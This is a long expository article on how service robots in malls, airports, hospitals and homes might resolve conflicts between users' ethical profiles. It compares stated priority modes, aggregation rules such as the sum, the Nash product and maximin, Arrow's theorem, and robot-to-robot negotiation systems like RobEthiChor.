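Ng has not tested the design on users. Ng proposes experiments comparing a hidden default, a stated mode, and a stated mode with a way to object, to test whether people understand the mode, regard the procedure as fair, and manage to object under time pressure. Ng accepts that objecting may be harder for some groups, and that people may not try if they think it is futile.

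Another difficulty in the station example is that the robot may finish helping with the lost wallet in a few minutes, before any staff arrive. The tourist's objection would then mostly benefit later travellers. The robot also still has to judge what is urgent, which is a large part of the decision here even though staff chose the principle. A tourist who asks the way to a platform, for example, may have a train leaving in two minutes. But like any fixed rule, the chosen mode gives an answer even when the users' grades do not settle the conflict.

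### Ethics for the whole system

Suppose ten robots in a mall each let hurried shoppers interrupt elderly ones, and each decision looks reasonable on its own. By the end of the day, elderly shoppers may have lost nearly every conflict, and no single robot would have a record of the overall pattern.

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) make the general argument in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*. They think ethics always involves several parties because it combines concern for others with a notion of justice, so research on one robot facing one dilemma leaves out most of society. They want engineers to specify the ethics of a "sociotechnical system", made up of people and organisations, the software agents that act for them, and the data and devices they use.

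Such a specification has two levels. An agent's "individual ethical posture" is how it responds to the preferences of people its actions affect. The "systemic ethical posture" is how the whole system treats everyone's preferences. An egalitarian system minimises differences in how well it satisfies people's preferences, while a utilitarian one maximises total welfare whatever the differences. When a hospital transfers a patient, for instance, the nurse and the physician act within the system. The patient usually doesn't, but still has a stake in its rules, which an engineer who thought only about the people giving instructions could easily overlook.

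The San Francisco blackout is a practical example of the argument. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could have required moving particular cars first, which is hard if the company treats each car as independent.

None of this proves that a central arbiter should make the decisions. Murukannaiah and colleagues write that the system is "not a separate running entity" and exists only in the interactions of its members. Stakeholders would negotiate its rules beforehand, and each agent would carry its own model of those rules and of other people's preferences. Robots that negotiate with each other could therefore meet the argument's requirements as well as a central arbiter could. Someone has to examine outcomes across all the robots, but logs like Ng's might be enough for that. The paper is a research agenda,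 so no results yet show how such a system would perform.

### Airports, hospitals and homes

Outside help can be slow, expensive or unavailable. It can also expose private facts, and users may be unable or unwilling to talk to each other. How serious these problems are depends on where the machine is used.

Most of these points apply in an airport, where the passengers are strangers. Even stating the priority mode reveals private information, because a passenger who hears that vulnerable people go first learns that the other person is vulnerable. Staff are around, but they have only until the doors close to decide who takes the elevator. Central scheduling is more realistic, since one operator can run all the robots and look up departure times. A mall is similar but probably has fewer staff to ask, which makes it a good setting for a robot that can decide alone.

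In a hospital, the case for outside help is much stronger. Staff are there day and night, they already rank patients' needs, and those treating a patient may see facts that the robot would have to keep from other patients. Delay is often tolerable too. The requests in the Boston study entered the system five minutes before they were due, so even a planner that typically took two minutes per decision was fast enough. Patients may be too ill to settle conflicts among themselves, but they rarely need to. The main problem is staff time, because a nurse who is answering a robot's questions isn't looking after patients. The 56.4 minutes in the Freiburg simulation covered only the physical and practical work of supporting the robots, not answering moral questions.

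A home has no staff to ask and usually no fleet to schedule, so direct settlement is the only form of outside help left. It takes little effort, and family members mostly know each other's circumstances. It can still fail when someone is asleep or out. The more serious problem is unequal power, which Reichert and colleagues don't include among their reasons for keeping the decision inside the robot. A child who wants a cooler bedroom can ask her father, who has the app on his phone, but he can refuse.

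## Third view: combining users' scores by a formula

A thermostat could use a formula to combine a family's preferences. Each person would score the possible temperatures, and the thermostat would choose the one with the best combined score. The daughter's wish for a cooler bedroom would count whether or not her father agreed. His scores could count double, but only if somebody wrote that weight into the formula, where the rest of the family could find it and object.

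This openness is a large part of the case for aggregation, combining several people's scores or rankings into one decision by a formula. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this with stakeholders' views on how to allocate donor hearts. It turns each person's views into a list of weights, scales every list to the same length and takes the plain average, which then guides the allocation policy. Someone who thinks a plain average is wrong can identify the step they would change.

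A formula also needs no staff on duty and no conversation between strangers, and every user's profile affects the result. It gives an answer for any set of scores except a tie, but different formulas give different answers.

### Sum, product and maximin

Suppose a robot could serve Alice and Bob in three ways, and they score the options like this:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product | Lower score |
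|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | **22** | 40 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 20 | **96** | 8 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 | **9** |

The utilitarian sum adds everyone's scores and picks the option with the highest total, here A. Bob gets little from A, but choosing it over B gives Alice 8 more points and Bob only 6 fewer.

The Nash product multiplies the users' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each user would get if there were no agreement. If u is a user's score for an option and d is their score at the disagreement point, the machine picks the option that maximises (u − d) for Alice times (u − d) for Bob. The table sets both d's to zero, so the machine simply multiplies the scores and picks B. Under this rule, halving Bob's gain lowers the product as much as halving Alice's, however large hers is, and an option that gains either user nothing gets zero.

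The disagreement point can change the answer. Suppose that without an agreement Alice keeps the robot because she asked first, which is worth 10 to her and nothing to Bob. Option A now gives gains of 10 and 2, for a product of 20, while B gives 2 and 8, for a product of 16. Option C is ruled out because Alice would do better with no agreement. A therefore replaces B as the option with the highest product, so the choice of default rule partly determines the outcome.

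Maximin picks the option whose lowest individual score is highest, which here is C. Alice scores 3 points lower under C than under B, while Bob scores 1 point higher. The rule is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society mainly by how its worst-off members fare.

Maximin protects the person who fares worst, even if the result is less equal. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two people and two possible group decisions. The first decision differs from one person's views on 1 point and from the other's on 3. The second differs from each person's views on 4 points. Maximin picks the first, while a rule that minimises the gap between people picks the second, although it is worse for both of them. The paper also shows that no rule of either kind always follows the majority. For example, if two people disagree and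 ninety-eight more join one side, the compromise doesn't change.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, put the three main rules on a scale of aversion to inequality, with the sum at zero, the product at one and maximin at infinity. A designer could also choose a point between these values. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies rules for triage in which the degree of aversion varies.

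In the mall example, the sum also gives no decision in the two variants that the users' grades left undecided. The person in a hurry gets 3 + 3 and the elderly person 2 + 4, a tie at 6. The product puts the person in a hurry ahead by 9 to 8, and maximin does so by 3 to 2. Both rules rank an option that everyone rates moderately above one that divides people, and Alice and Bob give urgency the same grade but disagree about old age.

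*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios built on simple games, contains a similar case. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The sum of their scores is often the same whether both swerve or only one does, while the product and maximin rules rank both swerving higher. Across the whole benchmark, the three rules largely agree.

### Arguments over the right formula

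Harsanyi's argument for the sum asks moral judges to take an impersonal point of view, as if they had an equal chance of being Alice or Bob. Someone in that position could expect (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 points from option A, 10 from B and 9 from C, so a rational person would choose A. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that this leads to the plain average without any additional ethical assumption.

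He also proved a theorem that does not rely on the imagined lottery. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) summarises it, if preferences satisfy the usual conditions for rational choice under risk, and society's preferences also respect unanimity and impartiality, society's preferences amount to a weighted sum of individual ones. The same work describes this mathematical framework as morally neutral because, with a few changes, it could also represent egalitarian principles.

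Rawls used a similar thought experiment and arrived at maximin. A cautious person might prefer a certain 9 from option C to an even chance of 20 or 2, so the argument seems to depend on how much risk it is reasonable to take. But caution may not fully explain people's dislike of inequality. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked a nationally representative sample of 300 people in the UK to evaluate uncertain levels of life satisfaction for themselves and for others. Most were averse to risk in their own lives, and participants were even more averse to inequality across society. The researchers conclude that average life satisfaction is a poor guide for policy.

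Sharing more evenly may reduce the total only slightly. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares learning agents that gather apples in a simulated world. When the researchers selected the agents' settings for the largest total harvest, the agents gathered 1,405 apples. When they selected for the largest Nash product, a different set of agents gathered 1,353, about 4% fewer, and the measure of shared welfare rose from 65 to 270. But in another game, the settings with the largest product made some agents equal only by reducing their harvest to that of ordinary selfish learners.

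### What people call the best compromise

Philosophers usually defend these rules with a few well-chosen examples. Moore and colleagues instead generated scenarios by computer and asked members of the public to judge them. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". Numbers showed how much each group would benefit, in days of waiting saved, minutes of travel saved, dollars off a medical visit, or extra years of life.

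In one scenario with three groups, the first proposal saves one group $51 and the other two $1 each. The second saves the first group $1 and the others $101 each, and the third saves each group $51. The second proposal has the highest sum, 203 against 153 for the third, but the third has the highest product.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, in which the sum's choice covers the largest area, or a three-dimensional chart, in which the product's choice fills the largest volume, or both. They were US residents with long experience on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of 3,239 people who took a qualifying test on reading the charts, 646 passed. Each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules disagree:

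| Chart shown | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |
| Area | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 |

Random guessing would put about 72 answers in each column. The product won by the widest margin with the area chart, which the researchers designed to display the sum. The result without a chart is harder to interpret, because more people chose the proposal that neither rule selects than the sum's proposal. Where the two rules agreed, only 56 of 132 answers without a chart matched them, compared with 97 with the area chart. Many people without a chart probably struggled with the numbers.

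These scenarios also test less than they seem to. The outcomes could only be 1, 51 or 101. With those numbers and equal groups, the sum and the product favor different proposals only when one proposal gives every group 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. All the answers in the table therefore address much the same question. Someone who refuses to leave a group with almost nothing would choose the proposal with the higher product every time, and so would someone who follows maximin. Moore and colleagues themselves doubt that people multiply in their heads.

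Their other tests partly address this worry. A second set of scenarios, with outcomes anywhere from 1 to 101, showed the same trend. Participants also preferred the product to maximin where the two differed. They preferred it to a sum with a penalty for unequal outcomes as well, except at two penalty settings where the penalized sum never disagreed with the product. Earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues had found that people prefer the sum to maximin. Together, the results suggest that most people want a rule between the sum and maximin, though not necessarily the product.

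The choice between sum and product matters more often in some datasets than in others. In the second set of generated scenarios, the rules disagreed about 17% of the time. Moore and colleagues then applied both rules to three existing datasets, making rough assumptions about whose scores to count and how heavily. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, which lists values for and against everyday actions. They disagreed in 3 of 291 cases from NLPositionality, where demographic groups rate behaviour, and in 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should save. In one Moral Machine comparison of five countries, the sum favoured saving the larger number, while the product favoured saving humans over animals.

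A sample of carefully screened American online workers can't show what people elsewhere think, as the researchers acknowledge. There seems to be no direct replication in another country. Cooper and colleagues' British results are similar, but their study did not test the product. Asking for the best compromise may also favour even outcomes, since people could think a different proposal is the right thing to do. The participants judged strangers' waiting times and medical bills, which come in common units, whereas Alice and Bob each have a stake in the result and disagree about how much old age should count.

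### From the majority to the outlier

Another family of methods combines the profiles themselves, before any particular conflict arises. It looks for a group profile as close as possible to everyone's own. For one disposition, if gᵢ is user i's grade and wᵢ is the weight that user carries, the machine chooses the group grade G that makes this total as small as possible:

w₁|g₁ − G|ᵖ + w₂|g₂ − G|ᵖ + … + w_N|g_N − G|ᵖ

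The number p determines how much large disagreements matter. Suppose five users with equal weights grade "give precedence to elderly people" 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5. With p = 1, the group grade is 1, the median, and the user who gave a 5 has no effect. With p = 2, the group grade is 2, the mean. As p grows towards infinity, it approaches 3, halfway between the lowest and highest grades, because only those two grades still matter.

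Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treated combining people's values as a problem of this kind, known as ℓp-regression. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, called p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the largest single disagreement. They tried the method on two sets of real data.

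The first used other researchers' estimates of how residents of a Dutch municipality ranked five values, based on the residents' views on energy policy. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. At p = ∞, all five values tied, which is no help in choosing a policy. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest gap between anyone's ranking and the group's from 3 places to 2, but raised the average gap by up to 8%.

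The second dataset, the European Values Study, shows how much can depend on the settings. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 34 countries' preferences between religiosity and permissiveness. A figure above 0.5 means that the group prefers religiosity:

| p | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

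With population weights, the result for Europe is permissive at p = 2 and religious at p = 3. At p = ∞ the weights have no effect, so Georgia, which has the most extreme preference at 0.94, influences the result as much as it would with Germany's population. No fact about Europe determines the right p. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot the results for many values of p before choosing one. This is sensible, but it also lets decision-makers choose p based on the result it gives.

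### Several agreements in place of one

One way to avoid an empty consensus is to let people form groups and compute a separate agreement for each, as Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) do in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*. Each person starts with their own values and a limit on how far they are willing to move from them. A software agent for each person connects to agents whose values lie within both people's limits. It then moves its values step by step towards those of its neighbours, while an opposing force pulls them back towards the person's original values, most strongly on the values that person cares about most. Agents drop connections that exceed the limits and add new ones that fit. Eventually each connected group settles on shared values.

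The researchers tested this on 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. The participants had not said how far they would move from their own values, so the researchers set the limits from the distances between people's values. The tightest limit produced 45 groups, one of them large and many with a single member. Progressively looser limits produced 8, 3 and 1. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the version with 8 groups, which fitted people nearly as well as the version with 45. The 8 groups wanted very different things, with one ranking becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country first and another ranking it last.

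In the European data, which now covered 36 countries, an intermediate limit produced two groups. One was mainly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity, while the other was mostly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. In both case studies, people's values were closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus that Lera-Leri and colleagues' method produced. Part of this improvement is automatic, because an agreement among a smaller group of similar people will always be closer to its members' values.

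Several agreements are useful only if different groups can have different outcomes. The Dutch municipality could adopt a different energy policy in each district, as the researchers suggest. A single robot can't go to the bathroom and the pharmacy at once, so if Alice and Bob end up in separate groups, it still has to choose between them. The method may be more useful for setting up profiles. A new user could start from the agreement of the group they most resemble, instead of one default for everybody.

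### Comparing one person's numbers with another's

Every formula so far puts Alice's and Bob's numbers into the same calculation. Suppose Bob holds exactly the same views about options A, B and C but expresses them in numbers five times as large, as 10, 40 and 45. The sum now selects C instead of A, and maximin selects B instead of C. A scale from 1 to 5 prevents this, but people can still use the scale differently. If Alice uses all of it and Bob gives everything a 4 or a 5, her opinions will usually move the total more than his.

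Criticism of this kind had turned many economists against adding up people's welfare at all by the time Harsanyi wrote *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His later encyclopedia entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), points out that different rules need different comparisons. The sum needs comparable differences, so a step from 2 to 3 must mean as much for Alice as for Bob, but their scales can start at different points. Maximin needs comparable levels because it depends on who is worse off.

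He answers the sceptics that people make such comparisons all the time, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. People differ in how much they enjoy things because of their genes, education and experience, so in principle we could work out another person's enjoyment from these characteristics and their situation. In practice we know little about the psychology and will often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but that doesn't make the comparisons meaningless.

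Harsanyi is less confident about unusual tastes. If a group of people claim to love an obscure form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Moral grades look more like this case than like the concert ticket. We can fairly easily imagine how much Bob needs the pharmacy, but it is much harder to say whether his 4 for elderly people expresses a stronger conviction than Alice's 3 for urgency.

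The Nash product avoids part of the problem, because multiplying all of Bob's gains by five multiplies every product by five, and the machine still picks B. But the machine still needs each user's disagreement point, and using the product means treating a doubling of Alice's gain as equal to a doubling of Bob's, which is also a judgement about how the two users compare.

A designer can also treat grades as votes instead of measurements. In an election, everyone gets one vote whether or not they care equally, and a machine can likewise give every user the same total influence. The method of scaling can change the result. Alice's six grades and Bob's six grades both add up to 19, so scaling them to equal totals leaves the 6–6 ties in place. Scaling them to equal length (the square root of the sum of squares), as in the heart transplant work, breaks both ties in favour of the person in a hurry,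 by 0.728 to 0.726. That difference is too small to decide who gets the robot, so the machine should treat it as a tie.

### Arrow's theorem

If numbers are so hard to compare, a machine could use only each person's ranking of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has a serious cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. In plain words:

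- The method must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It must always produce a proper ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties. Majority voting between pairs fails here, since its results can run in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group.
- No single person's preferences may always decide the result.
- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. If Carol joins Alice and Bob in asking for the robot, what people think of her claim must not affect whether Alice's ranks above Bob's.

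With three or more options and at least two people, no method meets all five conditions. The result surprised people because each condition looks modest on its own.

The theorem doesn't apply when the robot has only two options, to stay with Alice or leave with Bob. If two users disagree about which it should do, they are simply tied. The theorem becomes relevant once Carol arrives or the robot could also fetch a guard.

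The usual reply is to give the method more information than rankings. Arrow ruled this out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi argued that this was too strict, and if he is right, the sum of users' scores meets all the remaining conditions. Even someone who agrees with Arrow about adding can use grades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If a 4 means roughly the same thing to everyone, a group of users could rank claims by their median grade without adding across people. But Reichert and colleagues formally define a profile as only an ordering of dispositions, which rules this reply out.

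Another reply is to give up a condition, and Arrow himself accepted that a method need not always satisfy all of them. The last condition is the most controversial, but a machine that breaks it can behave strangely. *GT-HarmBench* uses each player's lowest payoff in the game as the disagreement point for the Nash product. Suppose Alice and Bob score option A at 20 and 2, option B at 12 and 8, and a third option at 0 and 0. B has the higher product, 96 to 40, so the machine chooses B. If Alice instead scores the third option at 10, her lowest payoff rises to 10, and A now has the higher product, 20 to 16. The choice changes even though both users score A and B as before and still like the third option least. A designer can prevent this by fixing the disagreement point in advance, for instance at whatever the default rule would give each user.

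## Fourth view: negotiation between user profiles

Adding Alice's scores to Bob's makes sense only if both use the same scale, and it is hard to tell whether they do. Negotiation between profiles never adds the two users' scores together. The machine uses Alice's scores to check whether Bob has the stronger claim, and separately uses Bob's scores to check whether Alice does. If only one of them should give way according to their own scores, that person gives way.

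Suppose the robot leaves Alice to help Bob. If it had used a formula, it might have to tell her that her claim lost because Bob's grades lowered the total. After a negotiation, it could tell her that her own grades put someone in Bob's position ahead of her. She might still be annoyed, but she would have little reason to complain that the robot had imposed a stranger's morals on her.

Most negotiating software deals with prices or resources and tries to get as much as it can for its owner. But as Memon and colleagues point out, a robot that follows its user's ethics may give up what it was sent to get, because its user believes the other person should have it.

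The method also avoids one problem that affected the formulas. If Bob expressed the same views in numbers five times as large, his scores for Alice's claim and his own would both rise fivefold, and the result would stay the same. But how a person uses the scale can still change the result when one claim rests on more conditions than the other. Suppose Bob grades his own single condition 3 and each of Alice's two conditions 1. He keeps the robot, 3 to 2. If he grades more generously and adds two points to each condition, he gives way, 6 to 5, even though the order of the conditions and the gaps between them are the same.

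Negotiation also helps protect users' privacy, at least when each user has a separate robot. Neither robot has access to the other user's profile, and each reveals facts about its own user one at a time, stopping once it has revealed enough for the negotiation.

### From a parking space to a single robot

Other researchers had already designed software agents that settle disputes for people while guarding their private information. In *PACCART* (2023), each user has an agent that knows their privacy requirements. It resolves conflicts with other users' agents while revealing as little as possible about those requirements, which are themselves private. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) has an example closer to the mall. Belle and Cadence both want a priority seat on public transport. Each can argue that she is older or that she has a more serious health condition, and a health argument outranks an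 age argument. To settle the dispute, both have to reveal something personal. But because they share this ranking, they agree on what should decide the matter and disagree only about who should have the seat.

Memon, Scoccia and colleagues proposed a method that needs no shared ranking in a short 2023 paper, *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* In its example, two self-driving cars, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, compete for the nearest parking space at a hospital. Each car has its passenger's ethical profile, which in this version lists principles in order of importance but doesn't grade them. Each car looks for the offer that best protects its passenger's principles among those the other car would accept. No principle is an absolute veto, so if every option violates at least one, the car picks the least bad option.

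The ordering alone doesn't define "best protects", and the proposal lists several possible tactics. A car could protect the most important principles first, or it could protect as many principles as possible, even if that means sacrificing an important one. A third tactic allows the car to violate a principle only after it has violated every less important one. If one offer breaks a passenger's top principle and another breaks three minor ones, a car using the first tactic would choose the offer that breaks the minor ones, while a car using the second would choose the offer that breaks only one. The researchers left the choice of tactic open. If the cars found no offer that satisfied both passengers' ethics, they would fall back on hard ethics alone, which here means traffic law. None of this existed as working software yet.

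RobEthiChor, which Memon and colleagues published in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in October 2025, replaces the tactics with grades and scores. An offer now names the task the sender wants to carry out, such as taking the elevator, and gives some of the conditions that support the sender's claim, whereas an offer in the parking example specified what each car would do.

In 2026, Reichert and colleagues moved the whole exchange into one robot, which plays both sides.

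### The exchange of offers

Both systems use the alternating-offers protocol, in which two parties take turns making proposals. The protocol goes back to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), which covers software that negotiates contracts for cloud services, counts it as one of two dominant protocols in that field. According to *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020), a party can only make a proposal, accept the other side's last proposal, or end the talks without agreement. The robot systems use only the two-party version, but *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes a common extension for more than two parties, in which anyone may accept the latest offer or make a new one.

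In the robots' version, the exchange works as follows:

1. The sender lists the conditions that are true of its user, leaving out any that the user has chosen to withhold. It puts the conditions that the user grades highest first.
2. It makes an offer, which asks for the contested task and discloses the first condition on the list. Each later offer repeats the earlier conditions and adds one more.
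3. The receiver scores the offer with its own user's grades and subtracts the score of its own user's claim. It accepts if the result is above zero.
4. If the result is zero or less, the receiver rejects the offer, becomes the sender and makes the next offer for its own user.
5. A side with no conditions left to add sends an empty offer. This keeps the negotiation open, so that it can still consider what the other side has left.
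6. When both sides have run out, the negotiation ends without agreement and the machine applies the default rule, usually first come, first served.

The acceptance test in step 3 can be written as

U = S(offer) − S(own claim)

where S is the score under the receiver's profile. The two sides of the subtraction contain different amounts of information. The offer includes only the conditions that the sender has disclosed so far, while the receiver's own claim always includes all of its user's conditions. Memon and colleagues reason that a robot knows its own user's situation from the start and may as well use all of it. This also makes it safe to accept early. If an elderly traveller's age alone beats Alice's full claim, further conditions would only widen the gap, unless one of them counted against the task.

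An emergency can override the negotiation at any stage, and so can organisational priorities in RobEthiChor. Unless the connection fails, the exchange always ends, because each side has a finite number of conditions to disclose. RobEthiChor limits how long a robot waits for a message in case the connection does fail.

In the mall, Bob is the one interrupting, so the robot starts with an offer on his behalf:

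| Offer | Judged by | Score of the offer | Score of the receiver's own claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob first, because he is elderly | Alice's grades | 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | rejected |
| Alice first, because she has a small child | Bob's grades | 5 | 4 | accepted |

The robot continues to the bathroom after two offers. It put the child first because Alice rates small children 4 and urgency only 3. The robot did not include her hurry in her offer, but did consider it when judging Bob's.

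The airport example takes one more offer. Bob's robot says that he is elderly, which is worth 2 by Alice's grades and isn't enough. Alice's robot replies that she is injured, and Bob's robot rejects this. Bob's robot then adds that he has a boarding emergency, which Alice grades 5. His claim now scores 7, and her robot lets him take the elevator first. (The paper puts Alice's own claim at 3 in one place and 4 in another, but she gives way in either case.)

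### Offers without concessions

When people haggle over a used car, the seller usually lowers the price and the buyer raises the offer until they agree. Software often negotiates in a similar way. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* describes a simple conceding agent that starts with the offer it ranks highest and moves to lower-ranked offers until the other side accepts.

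The robots never concede anything in this sense. Every offer made for Bob is that he should go first, and only the list of conditions changes. The robots never propose taking Alice to the bathroom and Bob to the pharmacy afterwards, or taking both of them if the two places are next to each other. The procedure is more like two people presenting evidence to each other than like bargaining.

Language models can negotiate more freely. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained models on 25 pairs of personas with opposed values. One persona cares only about speed, for example, and another always wants the cheapest option. The two agents talk until they agree on one plan for answering a user's question, and a separate model judges whether they really have agreed. It is instructed to count the matter as settled when both have consented to the same basic solution, even if small details remain open.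 Such agents could come up with a third option that neither started with. But this requires trusting a language model to recognise an agreement, whereas the robots' acceptance test is a subtraction that anyone can check.

Autili and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RobEthiChor, call for future systems that can negotiate over privacy, fairness and sustainability together without reducing them to a single measure of utility. RobEthiChor reduces a user's moral considerations to a single score, so enough small claims can outweigh a large one. Autili and colleagues also want the negotiation to account for people who are affected but don't take part. They regard the process itself as a moral matter, because who represents a person and how much the machine discloses about them can affect whether the result is legitimate.

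Both robot teams describe their scoring as inspired by utilitarianism, but it is only loosely utilitarian. A utilitarian would add up the benefits to everyone and might overrule Alice for Bob's sake, whereas the robots act on a negotiated result only if the losing user's own grades support it.

### RobEthiChor on two real robots

Memon and colleagues tested the system on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled robots, which exchanged offers over wifi. They first drew up 17 dispositions and 27 conditions, then invented 10 users. They wrote a short biography for each user and gave every user one set of grades and conditions for an airport and another for a hospital.

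The Alice in this test is a 29-year-old athlete who is pregnant as well as injured. Bob is a retired teacher of 67 who has age-related health problems and isn't a native speaker of English. At the airport, he is also rushing for a flight. In the hospital, both are injured and in emotional distress. If Alice's prenatal care and Bob's health problems both count as general medical needs, the published grades produce these scores:

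| Setting and profile | Alice's claim | Bob's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Airport, Alice's grades | 13 | 10 |
| Airport, Bob's grades | 9 | 14 |
| Hospital, Alice's grades | 17 | 16 |
| Hospital, Bob's grades | 14 | 13 |

At the airport, each profile favoured its owner, so the robots reached no agreement. Simply adding the grades would have put Bob first, by 24 to 22. In the hospital, Bob's own grades put Alice ahead by one point, and she went first.

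The 10 users form 45 pairs. The researchers ran each pair four times in each setting, which makes 180 runs per setting:

| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Runs without agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |

Within each setting, every pair got the same result in all four runs, whichever robot served which user and whoever made the first offer. The repeats show that the system is consistent but add no new conflicts, so it is more informative to count pairs than runs. Of the 45 pairs, 35 agreed at the airport and 33 in the hospital. For 16 pairs, the result differed between the two settings, so letting users grade each setting separately affected the outcome.

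The percentages describe these invented users, so they can't be used to predict how often real passengers would agree. They also depend on the grading scale. Memon and colleagues note that grades from 1 to 5 leave little room for one claim to stand out from another, which may have reduced the number of agreements.

A negotiation took 4 to 9 rounds and lasted 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 seconds at most, too short for anyone waiting for an elevator to notice. To find out when the delay would become a problem, the researchers generated random users with far larger profiles. With 25 dispositions and a tenth of the conditions true, the robots needed about 0.3 seconds. With 100 dispositions and every condition true, they needed 11.5 seconds. Moving the negotiation software to an ordinary computer nearby cut this to 6.25 seconds.

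Negotiation time grew roughly in line with the number of rounds, because the robots send messages over the network in every round. A large profile alone did not slow them down. The worst cases are unrealistic, since someone with 100 true conditions would have to be both a child and elderly. The invented users had at most 8 true conditions. If speed did become a problem, the researchers suggest disclosing several conditions per round, or setting a deadline and having each robot disclose everything it has left as the deadline approaches. Either change would give up some privacy.

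### How much the two robots reveal

In practice, revealing one fact at a time protects privacy well only when one claim is clearly stronger. In the hospital, Bob's claim scores 13 by his own grades. On the same reading of the profiles, Alice's scores 14 with all five of her conditions and no more than 13 with any four. Her robot would therefore have to reveal all five, including her pregnancy and her emotional distress, before his robot accepted.

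Negotiation doesn't protect users' privacy when it fails, because the robots end the talks only after each has made all its offers. By then, both have disclosed every condition their users were willing to share. This happened in more than a fifth of the airport runs, and the disclosure achieved nothing because the robots then had to use the default rule anyway.

The order of the offers also reveals some of a user's preferences. A robot that mentions its user's injury before her age reveals that she grades injuries at least as high as old age, even though it never sends her profile. The leak is small, and the information goes to a robot, not directly to the other passenger. Memon and colleagues have each robot destroy the offers it received once the negotiation is over, and they suggest that computing on encrypted data could add protection. Users can also withhold a condition, but then it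 can't strengthen their claim.

### Both sides in one robot

When one robot negotiates for both users, it has to load a second person's data during an errand and remove one person's data afterwards. Reichert and colleagues built this on ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, whose "lifecycle" components can be switched on and off while the rest of the system keeps running.

An idle robot holds no user's data. When Alice asks for the bathroom, the robot switches on a set of components that receives her profile and conditions and keeps them up to date. When Bob interrupts, it switches on an identical set for him, which keeps his data separate so that none of it ends up in Alice's profile. Once Bob's set is ready, the software that controls the robot's errands passes both requests to a negotiation manager. For each user, the manager has one component that makes offers and another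 that scores them. A central engine alternates between the two sides until one accepts or the offers run out.

The result then goes back to the errand controller, which changes the robot's destination if Bob has won. The robot switches off the loser's components, which deletes that person's data. The winner's data stay until the errand is finished.

This limits how long the robot keeps data about either of them, but it has drawbacks. If Bob wins, the robot deletes Alice's profile and conditions just as she becomes the person waiting. It would have to load them again if it came back for her and another shopper interrupted. The deletion also makes the decision harder to review later. Autili and colleagues want systems to keep explicit records of the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each moral choice, and a robot can't keep such a record if it deletes everything the choice was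 based on.

Inside one robot, there is also less reason to exchange partial offers. Two robots add one condition at a time to hide facts from each other. The mall robot already has all the facts about both users, so starting with Alice's child and leaving out her hurry protects no one's privacy. It could compare the two full claims once by Alice's grades and once by Bob's. If higher grades always strengthen a claim, this would give the same answer as the exchange of offers, except when each profile favours the other user. In that case, the order of the offers can matter. Partial offers might still help with explanations. The robot could tell Bob that it is staying with someone who has a small child, without mentioning anything else about her.

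### The self-negotiation results

Reichert and colleagues tested their system only in simulation. A virtual TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, stood in front of two rooms, one for each user's request, and drove to the winner's room. The researchers invented 10 users with up to 10 conditions and 6 dispositions each. They tested all 45 pairs twice, so that each user interrupted the other once. All 90 tests ended as the researchers had expected, and the result never depended on who interrupted whom. They give no separate agreement rate to compare with RobEthiChor's 77.8% and 73.3%.

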